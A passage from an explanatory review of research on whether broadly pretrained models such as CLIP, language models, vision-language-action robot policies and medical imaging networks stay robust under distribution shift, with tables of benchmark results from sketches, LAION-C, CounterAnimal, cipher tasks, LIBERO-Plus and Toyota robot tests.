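| The same styles, plus sketches of objects not on the answer list | 36.9% |
| The same styles, plus sketches of both groups | 44.3% |

Going from mostly photographs to every style, with sketches of the tested objects included, raises accuracy by 24.8 points. Subtraction splits that gain in two:

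transfer = 30.1 − 19.5 = 10.6 points (43%)

exposure = 44.3 − 30.1 = 14.2 points (57%)

Generalisation and having seen more both help broad models substantially. A model that has never trained on sketches gets about 50% more of them right if it has trained on other kinds of drawing. It gains even more from training on sketches themselves.

The models in the fourth row had trained on sketches, but not of any object in the test, and they reached 36.9%. The extra 6.8 points can be counted as exposure, because the models had seen the style, or as transfer, because they applied what they had learned from sketches of other objects. If they count as transfer, then transfer makes up 17.4 of the 24.8 points, or 70%, and only the last 7.4 points require sketches of the tested objects. The fourth row is also the closest match to the 2023 experiment, which left sketches of other objects in the training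 data. Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP did so well in that experiment because it could combine a familiar object with a familiar style.

A little exposure can do harm, as when adding sketches of the first group of objects to the training set lowered accuracy on the second group from 30.1% to 28.1%. The model probably learned a shortcut. When every training sketch shows an object from the first group, a model can learn to give every sketch one of those objects' names, which were among the possible answers in this test. Similarly, if a retailer adds sketches of chairs and backpacks to the training set but none of kettles, the classifier could become more likely to call a sketched kettle a chair.

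These proportions come from small models. Kempf and colleagues repeated the work with base collections of up to about 10 million pictures and got consistent results, but CLIP itself trained on 400 million. Their results also qualify the finding that captions don't matter. Training on varied styles made ordinary classifiers more robust too, but the CLIP models were consistently better, which the researchers attribute to the richness of the captions.

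### Inputs that the web lacks

Transfer also failed almost completely for doodles. Models trained on doodles of the first group of objects, along with all the other styles, recognised 50.7% of new doodles of those objects but only 1.7% of doodles of the second group. Kempf and colleagues found that doodles activated different neurons in the networks from other pictures of the same object. The models had learned doodles separately, so training on photographs and paintings of dogs did little to help them recognise a doodled dog.

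Radford and colleagues had reported a similar weakness when they introduced CLIP. CLIP is good at reading printed text, which is common on the web, but it scored only 88% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Logistic regression on the raw pixels, one of the simplest classifiers, does better. When the researchers searched the 400 million training images for anything that looked like the digits, they found almost nothing. They concluded that CLIP does little about the underlying problem of brittle generalisation, and that it relies instead on enough varied data making every input in-distribution, an assumption that MNIST shows is easily broken.

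The comparison is a little unfair to CLIP, since the simple classifier trained on MNIST digits and CLIP did not. A score of 88% with ten possible answers also shows considerable transfer. But most people would read nearly all the digits correctly, and CLIP's loss to a very basic specialist on such an easy task suggests that general models may do poorly on any input that seldom appears online.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) set out to make images that no web collection would contain. The usual test, ImageNet-C, adds blur, noise, fog or compression marks to photographs, but the web collection LAION contains many pictures with such flaws. *LAION-C* uses six stranger distortions. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, another redraws it in bent vertical lines, and a third shifts strips and colours as if the file were corrupt. The others cover it with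 geometric shapes, paste patches of other photographs over it, or make alternate squares much lighter and darker.

Each distortion comes in five strengths. The test set has 131,040 images, made by applying the distortions to 273 photographs in each of 16 broad classes, such as "dog", "boat" and "tool". These images are further from LAION than ImageNet-C is (about 70 against 40 on a standard measure of the distance between sets of pictures). Nineteen people took the same test in a darkened room. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table gives average accuracy over all distortions and strengths for the people and some of the models.

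| Model or person | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EVA giant | 30 million pictures, then ImageNet | 67.5% |
| EVA-02 large | 38 million pictures, then ImageNet | 66.8% |
| Vision transformer, large | OpenAI's CLIP, then ImageNet | 57.8% |
| Vision transformer, huge | CLIP on 2 billion LAION pairs, then ImageNet | 57.3% |
| Best person | | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | Not published | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Not published | 50.2% |
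| Vision transformer, base, 16-pixel patches | The full ImageNet collection | 47.1% |
| Average person | | 47.0% |
| Vision transformer, base, 32-pixel patches | CLIP on 2 billion LAION pairs, then ImageNet | 36.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 19.9% |

Four models did better than the best person on distortions that were very probably absent from their training data. Only a few years earlier, people had been far ahead on tests of this kind. This result is the best evidence that large pretrained models can generalise to kinds of input they weren't trained on.

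It is weaker evidence about broad pretraining in particular. All four of those models had further training on ImageNet after their pretraining, and the photographs behind LAION-C come from ImageNet's validation set, so the models already knew this type of photograph, though not the distortions. The published results include no zero-shot CLIP model. The closest they come to testing broad training without specialisation is with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general models from 2024, which both beat the average person but not the best one.

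Besides breadth, the models in these rows differ in patch size and training method. The base-sized transformer trained only on ImageNet's full collection beat a base-sized one pretrained on 2 billion image-text pairs from the web by more than 10 points, although the second model divides images into coarser patches. The two EVA models learned by filling in hidden parts of images, which Li and colleagues suggest helps when shapes or patches cover the object.

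The models may also reach their answers in a way that wouldn't work elsewhere. Their advantage over people was greatest where the distortion changed the brightness or hid most of the object. With alternating light and dark squares, the best model scored 98.6% and the best person 63.4%. Li and colleagues think models probably sometimes use scraps of background that remain visible, and they found that models and people tend to make mistakes on different pictures. Exposure to the distortions still helped a lot. Training the huge transformer on pictures with these same distortions raised its accuracy on the vertical lines from 51.2% to 93.6%.

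### Failures that breadth leaves in place

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) argues that pretraining helps with poor extrapolation but not with failures caused by bias in the training data. A classifier trained on a catalogue has to extrapolate when it is shown a sketch, because the catalogue contains nothing like it. Bias can make the classifier fail even on pictures similar to those in the catalogue. If nearly every kettle there is steel and nearly every teapot is white, a classifier that has learned to go by colour will mistake a white kettle for a teapot.

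They start from a simple case that they can solve exactly. A classifier has a list of weights w, one for each feature of the input x, and decides between two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, by the sign of w·x. Training lowers the loss

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y · w·x))

by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps. Each step is a combination of the training inputs. If no training picture has any pencil shading, the shading feature is zero in all of them, so no step ever changes its weight. That weight ends where it began. Provided that the loss has a minimum and the steps are of a suitable size, the final weights are

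ŵ = w_data + P · w_start

Here w_data depends only on the training data, w_start is the list of weights before training, and P keeps only the part of w_start that lies in directions in which the training data never vary. Pretraining supplies better starting weights, so it can change how the classifier uses shading, but it cannot change the weight on colour because that comes from the catalogue.

Large networks don't obey this formula exactly, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on altered ImageNet pictures. In one experiment, they tinted the training pictures to give a clue to the label, then removed that link in the test. Pretrained models did almost no better than one would expect from the accuracy of models trained from scratch. In other experiments, where the test pictures were upside down or had tints that never appeared in training, pretraining helped substantially.

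Results on natural shifts were similar. Of 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, some had high effective robustness on sketches, but none gained more than 1.8 points on ImageNetV2. The largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion captioned images. Pretraining adds little on ImageNetV2 because its images look much like those in ImageNet.

Biased training data needs a different remedy. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model trained to spot blond hair tends to do badly on blond men. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that starting from CLIP hardly helped when they trained it further on the whole collection. They then took portraits of 32 women, edited a copy of each to switch the hair from blond to another colour or the reverse, and trained the same CLIP model on only those 64 pictures. It became accurate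 and robust, even though the set contained no men. The carefully chosen pictures removed the bias, and pretraining made up for how few there were.

Pretraining data have their own biases, which a zero-shot model inherits directly. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tests for these biases with CounterAnimal, a dataset of about 13,000 wildlife photographs sorted by background. One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. For the 21 CLIP models listed in the paper, average accuracy was 9 to 30 percentage points lower on the harder backgrounds than on the easier ones. ImageNet models were less affected, although CLIP models had been more robust in the ImageNet tests.

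That reversal needs the same caution as CLIP's lead on ImageNet-A. Wang and colleagues kept only the animals and backgrounds on which a particular CLIP model's accuracy varied by more than 5 points, so CLIP models were bound to look worse on the resulting dataset. But accuracy also dropped in models that weren't used to choose the pictures, which shows that CLIP models trained on different web collections share many weaknesses.

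Researchers disagree about whether the background causes the drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that background cues can't be the whole explanation. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) hid one region of a picture at a time from a CLIP model to see which region its answer depended on. They traced only 6.2% of the errors on the easy photographs, and 7.3% on the hard ones, to the background. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, and some of the harder photographs also showed the animal in a different pose.

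Agarwal and colleagues' own follow-up test suggests that the background matters more than that. They used an image editor to put 33 kinds of object in front of 20 different backgrounds, and CLIP's accuracy fell by 24 points on average and by more than 50 for some objects. Poor editing could explain part of the drop, but people who checked the edited images for *Concept Regions Matter* (2026), the conference version of the paper, rated them 4.86 out of 5 for keeping the object intact. CLIP does seem to rely on backgrounds, though the drop on CounterAnimal is a poor measure of how much.

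Learning from captions also creates weaknesses that have little to do with scenery. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP handled misleading visual cues better than linear classifiers, which give each class a fixed set of weights. But CLIP did significantly worse than those classifiers when class names were ambiguous or the picture contained writing.

More web data doesn't reliably remove the biases. On CounterAnimal, a mid-sized CLIP model (ViT-B/16) trained on OpenAI's 400 million pairs lost 16.5 points between the easy and hard photographs, and the same network trained on 2 billion pairs from LAION lost 20.0. Training on 2 billion pairs that had passed a stricter quality filter reduced the drop to 14.4 points. Larger networks also did better, and the largest one trained on the same 2 billion LAION pairs lost 10.6 points, still a sizeable drop for animals it usually recognises.

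## Are language models robust in the same way?

The CLIP experiments all used images. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues studied a similar question about text in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020), when pretrained language models were beginning to replace models built for a single task. They compared the two kinds of model on seven data sets. The older models included one that only counts words and an LSTM, which reads a sentence one word at a time. The newer ones were transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa, which had first learned to fill in hidden words in a large body of text. The researchers trained each model on one source, such as short reviews by film critics, and tested it on another, such as long reviews by ordinary viewers.

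The transformers' scores usually fell much less. On a task that asks how similar two sentences are in meaning, the LSTM's score fell by more than 35% when the sentences came from a new source, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. A BERT model trained on telephone calls to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 81.4% on calls, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. On IMDb film reviews, old and new models scored similarly on the standard test and differed mainly on the shifted one, so higher accuracy on standard tests doesn't fully explain the difference.

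Larger versions of BERT were no more robust than smaller ones. RoBERTa was more robust than the large version of BERT, and one of the biggest differences between them is that RoBERTa trained on more text. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, though, because some of the older models used word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) made from about 840 billion words and word pieces, while BERT trained on about 3 billion. However, *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten models and found the pretrained transformers less robust than the older kinds when exposed to noisy data.

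### Question answering and other tasks

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) measured the effective robustness of more than 350 language models that answer questions about a passage. The standard test was SQuAD, a set of questions on Wikipedia articles, and the 15 shifted test sets used text ranging from Amazon reviews to medical articles. The study scored answers by F1, which measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct one.

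Models fine-tuned on all of SQuAD followed a single trend, whatever their size or architecture, so their SQuAD scores roughly predicted their scores under shift. Training methods designed to improve robustness made no noticeable difference. But models with little or no training on SQuAD did better under shift than their SQuAD scores predicted. Some of these answered zero-shot, some had a few solved examples in the prompt (in-context learning), and others were trained on a small number of examples to write out the answer. For GPT models, the advantage shrank as the number of training examples grew from 16 to 1,024.

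CLIP showed the same pattern, and a similar limitation applies here. The best fully fine-tuned model and the best in-context model did about equally well on the shifted sets, but the fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD, so accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer the in-context one.

A year later, general models were ahead on much of the shifted text. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of five tasks, each with one standard data set and three shifted ones. It compared small specialists, made by fine-tuning pretrained models on the standard data, with general models such as OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The table compares the specialists with text-davinci-003, which was given examples from the standard data in its prompt. Scores are accuracy for the first three tasks and F1 for the others, and each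 shifted score is an average over three data sets.

| Task | Specialist, standard | Specialist, shifted | General, standard | General, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the sentiment of a text | 90.9 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 73.7 |
| Spot toxic comments | 88.6 | 59.6 | 78.2 | 68.3 |
| Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 89.4 | 45.5 | 71.2 | 53.2 |
| Pick out names | 79.9 | 54.2 | 48.6 | 48.5 |
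| Answer questions about a passage | 93.1 | 50.8 | 82.3 | 60.6 |

The specialists won on all five standard data sets. The general model had the better average on shifted data in every task except picking out names, though it won on only 9 of the 15 individual shifted data sets.

The choice of data sets also favoured the general model. To make the benchmark hard, Yuan and colleagues looked for sets that differed from the standard data, and preferred those on which a fine-tuned specialist did worst. Their sentiment model, trained on Amazon reviews, scored 47.4% and 49.9% on two of the sets they kept, but 92.7% on IMDb film reviews and 89.3% on Yelp reviews, both of which they left out. A specialist facing an ordinary change of source might therefore lose far less than the table suggests.

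Standard scores also predicted shifted scores less reliably than in the ImageNet tests. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, models' shifted accuracy first fell as standard accuracy rose, then recovered. Yuan and colleagues suggest that moderately capable models rely on a shortcut, such as how many words the two sentences share, and that stronger models learn to ignore it.

### What is new to a model trained on the web?

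A letter is clearly a new kind of text for a specialist trained on telephone calls, but it is much harder to say what is new to a model trained on a large part of the web. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the general models may have trained on some of the shifted data sets, which would inflate their scores. They consider a shift certain only when the test material appeared after the model's developers had finished collecting training data.

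New test problems may still resemble ones a model was trained on. A mathematics problem published last month can't have been in an older model's training text, but thousands of similar problems probably were. Using recent problems prevents the model from remembering the answers, but the model still benefits from practice on that type of problem.

Researchers can also change existing questions. Rewording a question keeps the answer the same, but a model benefits less from having seen the original text. Researchers can also alter the rules of a task so that the answer changes, and a model that repeats the memorised answer will then be wrong.

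*ThinkBench* (2025) tests models on rewritten versions of both older and newer problems. Every model did somewhat worse on rewritten reasoning problems than on the originals. For most models, the drop was much smaller on 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, than on older AIME problems. The researchers conclude that the older problems had leaked into training data. A drop on rewritten problems alone could mean that the models had memorised the originals or that the rewritten versions were harder. Comparing the drops on old and new problems helps separate these explanations, provided that rewriting affects the difficulty of both equally.

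### Reworded questions

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing benchmark questions left the ranking of language models fairly stable but lowered their scores significantly. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that a model becomes robust to rewording on a task as it gets good at that task, so this sensitivity is mostly not a fixed trait of the model.

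They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six data sets, which ranged from film reviews to graduate-level science problems. Each question came in 24 versions, made by combining two phrasings, two numbers of solved examples, two settings for the randomness of the output and three noise conditions, such as replacing spaces with tabs. A model counted as robust on a question only if all its answers agreed:

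robustness = (questions with 24 matching answers) / (all questions)

Robustness rose almost point for point with accuracy (slope 1.05), and accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On the film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave matching answers for 81% to 94% of the reviews.

Some connection is inevitable, because a model that is always right is also always consistent. But suppose a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random. The chance that it gets all 24 versions of a question right is

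0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.48

The real models were far more consistent than that, so their errors must be concentrated on certain questions.

The trend had exceptions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, yet the larger model was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the larger model was 6 points more accurate and about 40 points more robust. A developer looking only at benchmark scores would not have seen either difference in robustness.

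FinQA, a set of questions about financial tables, is another exception. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues took their FinQA results from an existing benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B got only 4% of the answers right but had the highest robustness of 14 models, at 63%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most accurate, got 47% right and had a robustness of 59%. In that benchmark, robustness means how little a model's score on each question varies, so a model that fails every time counts as very robust.

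The results of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues support a more cautious conclusion than their own, which is that models are already reliable on older, easier tasks and suitable for use there. Even on film reviews, the least consistent model changed its answer at least once on 19% of the questions. That might be acceptable for sorting reviews but not for sorting patients by urgency. The researchers also left out closed models, asked for final answers without written reasoning, and made only light changes to the prompts.

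High accuracy may also partly reflect familiarity with the task. The film-review data set dates from 2011, and judging whether a review is positive is a very common exercise. The models' answers matched across 24 versions, so they probably had not memorised the questions, but they may still have been trained on many similar examples.

Average accuracy can hide a lot of instability. In a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tested four models and found that one phrasing was rarely the best or worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variability per example came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example. With a new phrasing, a model may correct some answers and get about as many others wrong, leaving its total score almost unchanged. This fits with Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' finding that each type of prompt change had a very small effect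 on average accuracy.

Larger models have not reliably avoided the problem either, at least among the mostly older models covered by the research Sadrieh reviews. The largest Llama 2 chat model, released in 2023, had a 45-point gap between its best and worst prompts.

### Common and rare tasks

Rewording leaves the task unchanged. Another test is to give a language model a task that is no harder than a familiar one but much rarer in its training text.

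In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would do worse on rare tasks because they learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text. One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The most common shifts online are 1, 3 (used by Julius Caesar) and 13 (used on message boards to hide text from casual readers).

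The prompt gave the size of the shift and an example. GPT-4 decoded at least 50% of the sentences for each of the three common shifts and less than 3% for each of the other shifts, even though a shift of 2 should be no harder than a shift of 3. The table shows this and other pairs of tasks.

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rarer version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Shift of 1 | 82% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
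| Make a word from a list of words | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort numbers | Descending order | 80% | Ascending order | 82% |

The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the other has no special use. As a check, the gap disappears when the task is sorting numbers, because ascending and descending order are both common in internet text. But frequency doesn't explain everything, since GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, even though 13 was the most common in the web text that McCoy and colleagues examined.

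GPT-4 was also less accurate when the answer was an unlikely sequence of words, decoding 13% of those ciphers compared with 51% when the answer was a likely one. Its mistakes could be fluent. Given the coded form of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered the rules of 11 tasks. Models had to add numbers in base 9, for example, or judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. A programming task used an invented version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. The researchers wrote each task as a function

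f_w : X → Y

where w stands for the rules under which input X leads to output Y. The ordinary and altered versions need the same general procedure f but have different rules w. A model that has learned the procedure should do about equally well on both if they are equally difficult.

A model might also fail because it has misunderstood the new rules, so Wu and colleagues added easy questions to check. For base 9, for example, they asked which number follows a given one. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary ones. As with CLIP and sketches, only some of what the models had learned transferred. The ciphers are cleaner evidence about frequency, because it is easier to show that two shifts are equally hard than to show the same for two number bases or chess set-ups.

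### Reasoning models

All those results describe models from 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave it many of the same tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), and the gap between common and rare tasks nearly vanished. The model was 100% accurate at making words from first letters and 99.9% accurate at making them from second letters.

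Near-perfect scores can hide a weakness, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. With ciphers, it handled shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was a likely sentence, but did worse with the rarer shift of 12 when the answer was an unlikely one. Its overall accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

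Rare tasks could also take more reasoning. The model wrote far more intermediate text when using second letters than first letters, although its accuracy was almost the same. By late 2024, the original failures had mostly gone, but rarity still hurt performance on harder problems and increased the amount of reasoning needed. Models have improved greatly since o1-preview, so these gaps may have narrowed further or closed.

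More recent studies use different tests, and some are hard to compare with the earlier ones. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) found that the reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect at predicting what a program would do after a specified change, but scored below 50% on counterfactual questions. For those questions, the model must also infer something it wasn't told from what actually happened before it can work out what would have happened otherwise. The low scores may therefore reflect the difficulty of that inference rather than the rarity of the task.

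*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on open-ended what-if questions. All were far from perfect, though they did better on scientific and technical scenarios. Long chains of consequences are hard to predict even under ordinary assumptions, so these scores don't show how much the unusual premises contributed to the models' errors.

*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) isolates that contribution better. It compares models' accuracy on original databases and on versions with altered facts. To answer correctly, a model had to rely on the tables even when they contradicted what it had learned in training. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both versions when a question required reading only one cell. With the altered facts, its accuracy was 10.1 points lower on questions that needed more steps and 18.9 points lower on the hardest level,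 falling from 77.0% to 58.1%. The gaps were smaller for stronger models but did not disappear.

Here the failure has moved from reading an unfamiliar fact to using it over several steps. A simple calculation shows how a small weakness could produce this pattern. Suppose a model has a 5% chance at each step of using the familiar fact where it should use the altered one. The chance that this happens at least once in n steps is

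1 − 0.95ⁿ

That is 5% for one step but 23% for five. Testing a model only on short questions about unfamiliar material could therefore make it look much more robust than it would be on longer tasks.

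## Which holds up better when both do the same task?

A hospital or factory that needs a model for one job can train a specialist from scratch on examples of the job, use a general model as it is, or fine-tune a general model on the same examples. Some studies call a fine-tuned general model a specialist and others call it a general model, which makes their conclusions look more opposed than they are.

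In the most closely controlled comparisons, the fine-tuned general model usually does best, and in simulated robot tests its lead grows when conditions change. General models used without fine-tuning have a much weaker record.

### Robots that learned one task or many

A robot policy is a program that turns camera images and a robot's arm positions into movements. Developers often train one to copy people operating the robot by remote control. Policies trained this way on a single task tend to fail when the objects or surroundings change. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at Toyota Research Institute tested whether training on many tasks first makes a policy more robust.

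The team trained a general policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. It collected about 545 of those hours itself, across 532 tasks, and the rest came from public robot data. The policy plans the next 1.6 seconds of movement by refining random numbers in steps. It carries out the first half of the plan, then plans again with new camera images.

The comparison had three contestants, all with the same network design:

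- The single-task policy learned only from demonstrations of the task in the test.
- The unadapted general policy had the broad training and received a written instruction.
- The adapted general policy had the broad training, followed by fine-tuning on the task's demonstrations.

The single-task policy's image encoder came from CLIP, so the experiment measures what broad robot data adds to a policy that already has broadly pretrained vision.

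Two-armed robots did the tasks at a table. To set up each starting layout, an operator matched the scene to a reference picture laid over the camera view. The operator then ran the policies in random order, without knowing which was which, and reset the scene after each run. Every combination of task, policy and condition got 50 runs on real robots and, with a few exceptions, 200 in simulation. The published results cover 1,800 real runs and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

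The team created a shift in simulation by changing the lighting, camera positions, colours and textures, and in one setting by also adding clutter. On real robots, it either moved the task to a robot station that had supplied no fine-tuning data for that task or added new objects and clutter. The table compares each general policy with the single-task policy on 16 simulated tasks that were part of the broad training. It shows the number of tasks on which the general policy was better or worse by a statistically significant margin.

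| General policy | Conditions | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted | Normal | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Adapted | Shifted | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Unadapted | Normal | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Unadapted | Shifted | 4 | 10 | 2 |

Averaged over tasks, the adapted policy beat the single-task policy in every setting, simulated and real. The unadapted policy's average matched the single-task policy's in simulation and on real robots with new objects, but was worse on real robots in normal conditions and at a new station.

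The team suspects that the unadapted policy followed instructions unreliably because its language encoder was small. After the tests, the team also found that it had rescaled some pretraining data with the wrong constants. In a smaller simulated rerun, fixing the error made little difference in normal conditions but helped when conditions shifted, so the published results may understate the value of broad training.

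Adaptation also caused at least one strange failure. Under normal conditions, the adapted policy turned a cup upside down in only 33.5% of runs, well below both other policies. In 89 of the 200 runs, the robot never left its starting position. The policy did not freeze like this under shifted conditions.

The rise from 3 wins to 10 is easy to overread, because a count of significant wins depends on the number of runs as well as the size of the gap. If two policies both succeed with probability p, and each gets n runs, the standard error of the difference between their measured success rates is

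√(2p(1 − p) / n)

If both policies succeed half the time (p = 0.5), the standard error of the difference is 5 percentage points with 200 runs per policy and 10 points with 50. A difference has to be about twice the standard error to stand out from chance, so a real-robot test with 50 runs per policy could easily miss a 15-point gap. The count also doesn't measure how much each policy's performance fell when conditions changed. Simulation provides better evidence on that, because the average gap between the adapted and single-task policies widened under shift. The real-robot results add little, since the adapted policy won clearly on two of three tasks in normal conditions and in two of five comparisons under shift.

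The Toyota team also tested tasks that were absent from the broad training, including five long, difficult real-world tasks such as coring and slicing an apple or installing a bicycle rotor. The adapted policy had a clearly higher success rate on two of the five and completed more of the steps on four. For setting a breakfast table, it needed only 15% of the demonstrations to outperform a single-task policy trained on all of them. On five long simulated tasks, it matched the single-task policy with less than 30% of the data.

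In those five simulated tasks, the adapted policy had a clearly higher success rate on three tasks before the shift but only one after it, because both policies then failed most of the time. It still completed more steps on four of the five, which suggests that broad training had made it less brittle than the other policy, though still unreliable.

### What still breaks general robot policies

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how brittle general robot policies were by testing ten versions of vision-language-action models, which combine a model of pictures and text with a part that produces movements. The better ones succeeded more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. The researchers then changed one of seven things at a time, such as the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting position. Modest changes cut success from 95% to below 30%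 in some cases.

By 2026, newer models scored higher on the same test. *Libra-VLA* (Wei, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduced a model that first picks a rough direction of movement and then works out the details. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of another model, ABot-M0, on all 10,030 variants of the LIBERO-Plus tasks. The table gives success rates for these two models and two that Fei and colleagues tested. None of the four had trained on the LIBERO-Plus changes.

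| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | Libra-VLA | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard LIBERO) | 94.2% | 97.1% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| Camera viewpoint | 15.8% | 59.7% | 68.9% | 65.7% |
| Arm's starting position | 6.6% | 37.2% | 48.8% | 60.8% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 92.7% | 83.9% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 97.9% | 94.9% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 93.4% | 94.1% |
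| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 86.3% | 90.2% |
| Layout of objects | 70.4% | 77.1% | 77.5% | 79.1% |

Libra-VLA averaged 79.5% success over all the changes, and ABot-M0 averaged 80.0%. Both handle new lighting and backgrounds almost as well as the standard tasks, but they fail on at least about a third of tasks when the camera or the arm starts in a different position.

LIBERO-Plus shows that a broadly pretrained model can be very brittle after fine-tuning, but it can't show whether a specialist would have dropped further, because it includes no policy trained from scratch on one task. The scores also depend on much besides pretraining. Libra-VLA had no large-scale pretraining on robot data, although it started from a general model of pictures and text. In tests by Fei and colleagues, a version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera succeeded 16.8% of the time under new camera viewpoints,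 compared with 59.7% for the version with one.

The fairly high scores for reworded instructions are partly misleading, because a model that ignores its instructions won't be affected by new wording. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks when its instructions were blank. When they asked models to pick up a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

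Training on the changes helps with only some of them. After Libra-VLA trained on LIBERO-Plus, its success rate with new camera viewpoints rose from 68.9% to 94.5%, but its success rate fell from 48.8% to 41.8% with new starting positions and from 92.7% to 83.2% with reworded instructions. Its average success rate rose by less than 3 percentage points.

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same limit when only the robot's hardware and set-up changed. The researchers tested nine models with 11 kinds of fault, including twisted cameras, worn gripper pads and commands carried out too strongly or too weakly. They set each fault at five levels of severity and did 500 runs for each combination of fault, level and group of tasks. For the eight models that did all the tasks, average success fell from 93.2% with normal hardware to 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest.

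One of the models was a copy of OpenVLA-OFT with extra training on the LIBERO-Plus changes. At the middle level, it succeeded 78.7% of the time with a moved camera, compared with 59.0% for the original. But the two were within about 2 points of each other on faults that leave the camera images unchanged, such as an arm that moves at a slight angle to the commanded direction. Another model, X-VLA, was hardly affected by that fault (96.8%) but succeeded only 32.9% of the time when the main camera was twisted. Cui and colleagues think X-VLA copes with the angled arm because it outputs the position the hand should reach, which lets it keep correcting errors. Most of the other models output a change in position, so their errors can build up.

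In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 22 disturbances, with 13,400 runs per model. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of normal runs and 40% to 63% of disturbed ones. On average, they kept only 33% of their normal success rate when something blocked part of the camera's view, and 48% when their commands arrived late. Some weaknesses were specific to certain models. When the instruction contained distracting text, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.4% of its normal success rate, while several others kept more than 60%.

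The two benchmarks gave different results for errors in the reported position of the robot's hand. Chen and colleagues found that these errors were the second most damaging disturbance, cutting the models' success to 39% of normal. Cui and colleagues found no effect at their middle level of disturbance and concluded that the models locate the arm by sight. Both groups tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference. The groups may have used errors of different sizes or fed them to the models differently.

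### Medical scans from a new source

One argument for broad pretraining in medicine is that labelled data is scarce. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, a 2025 review of more than 150 studies, explains that experts have to label medical images by hand, which is slow and expensive, whereas a model can pretrain on unlabelled images.

In *nnFoundation*, Ulrich Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pretrained two networks to fill in hidden parts of 2.1 million three-dimensional CT, MRI and PET scans from 125 sources. This dataset is broad for radiology, though much narrower than the web. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on particular tasks and compared them with networks of the same type trained from scratch.

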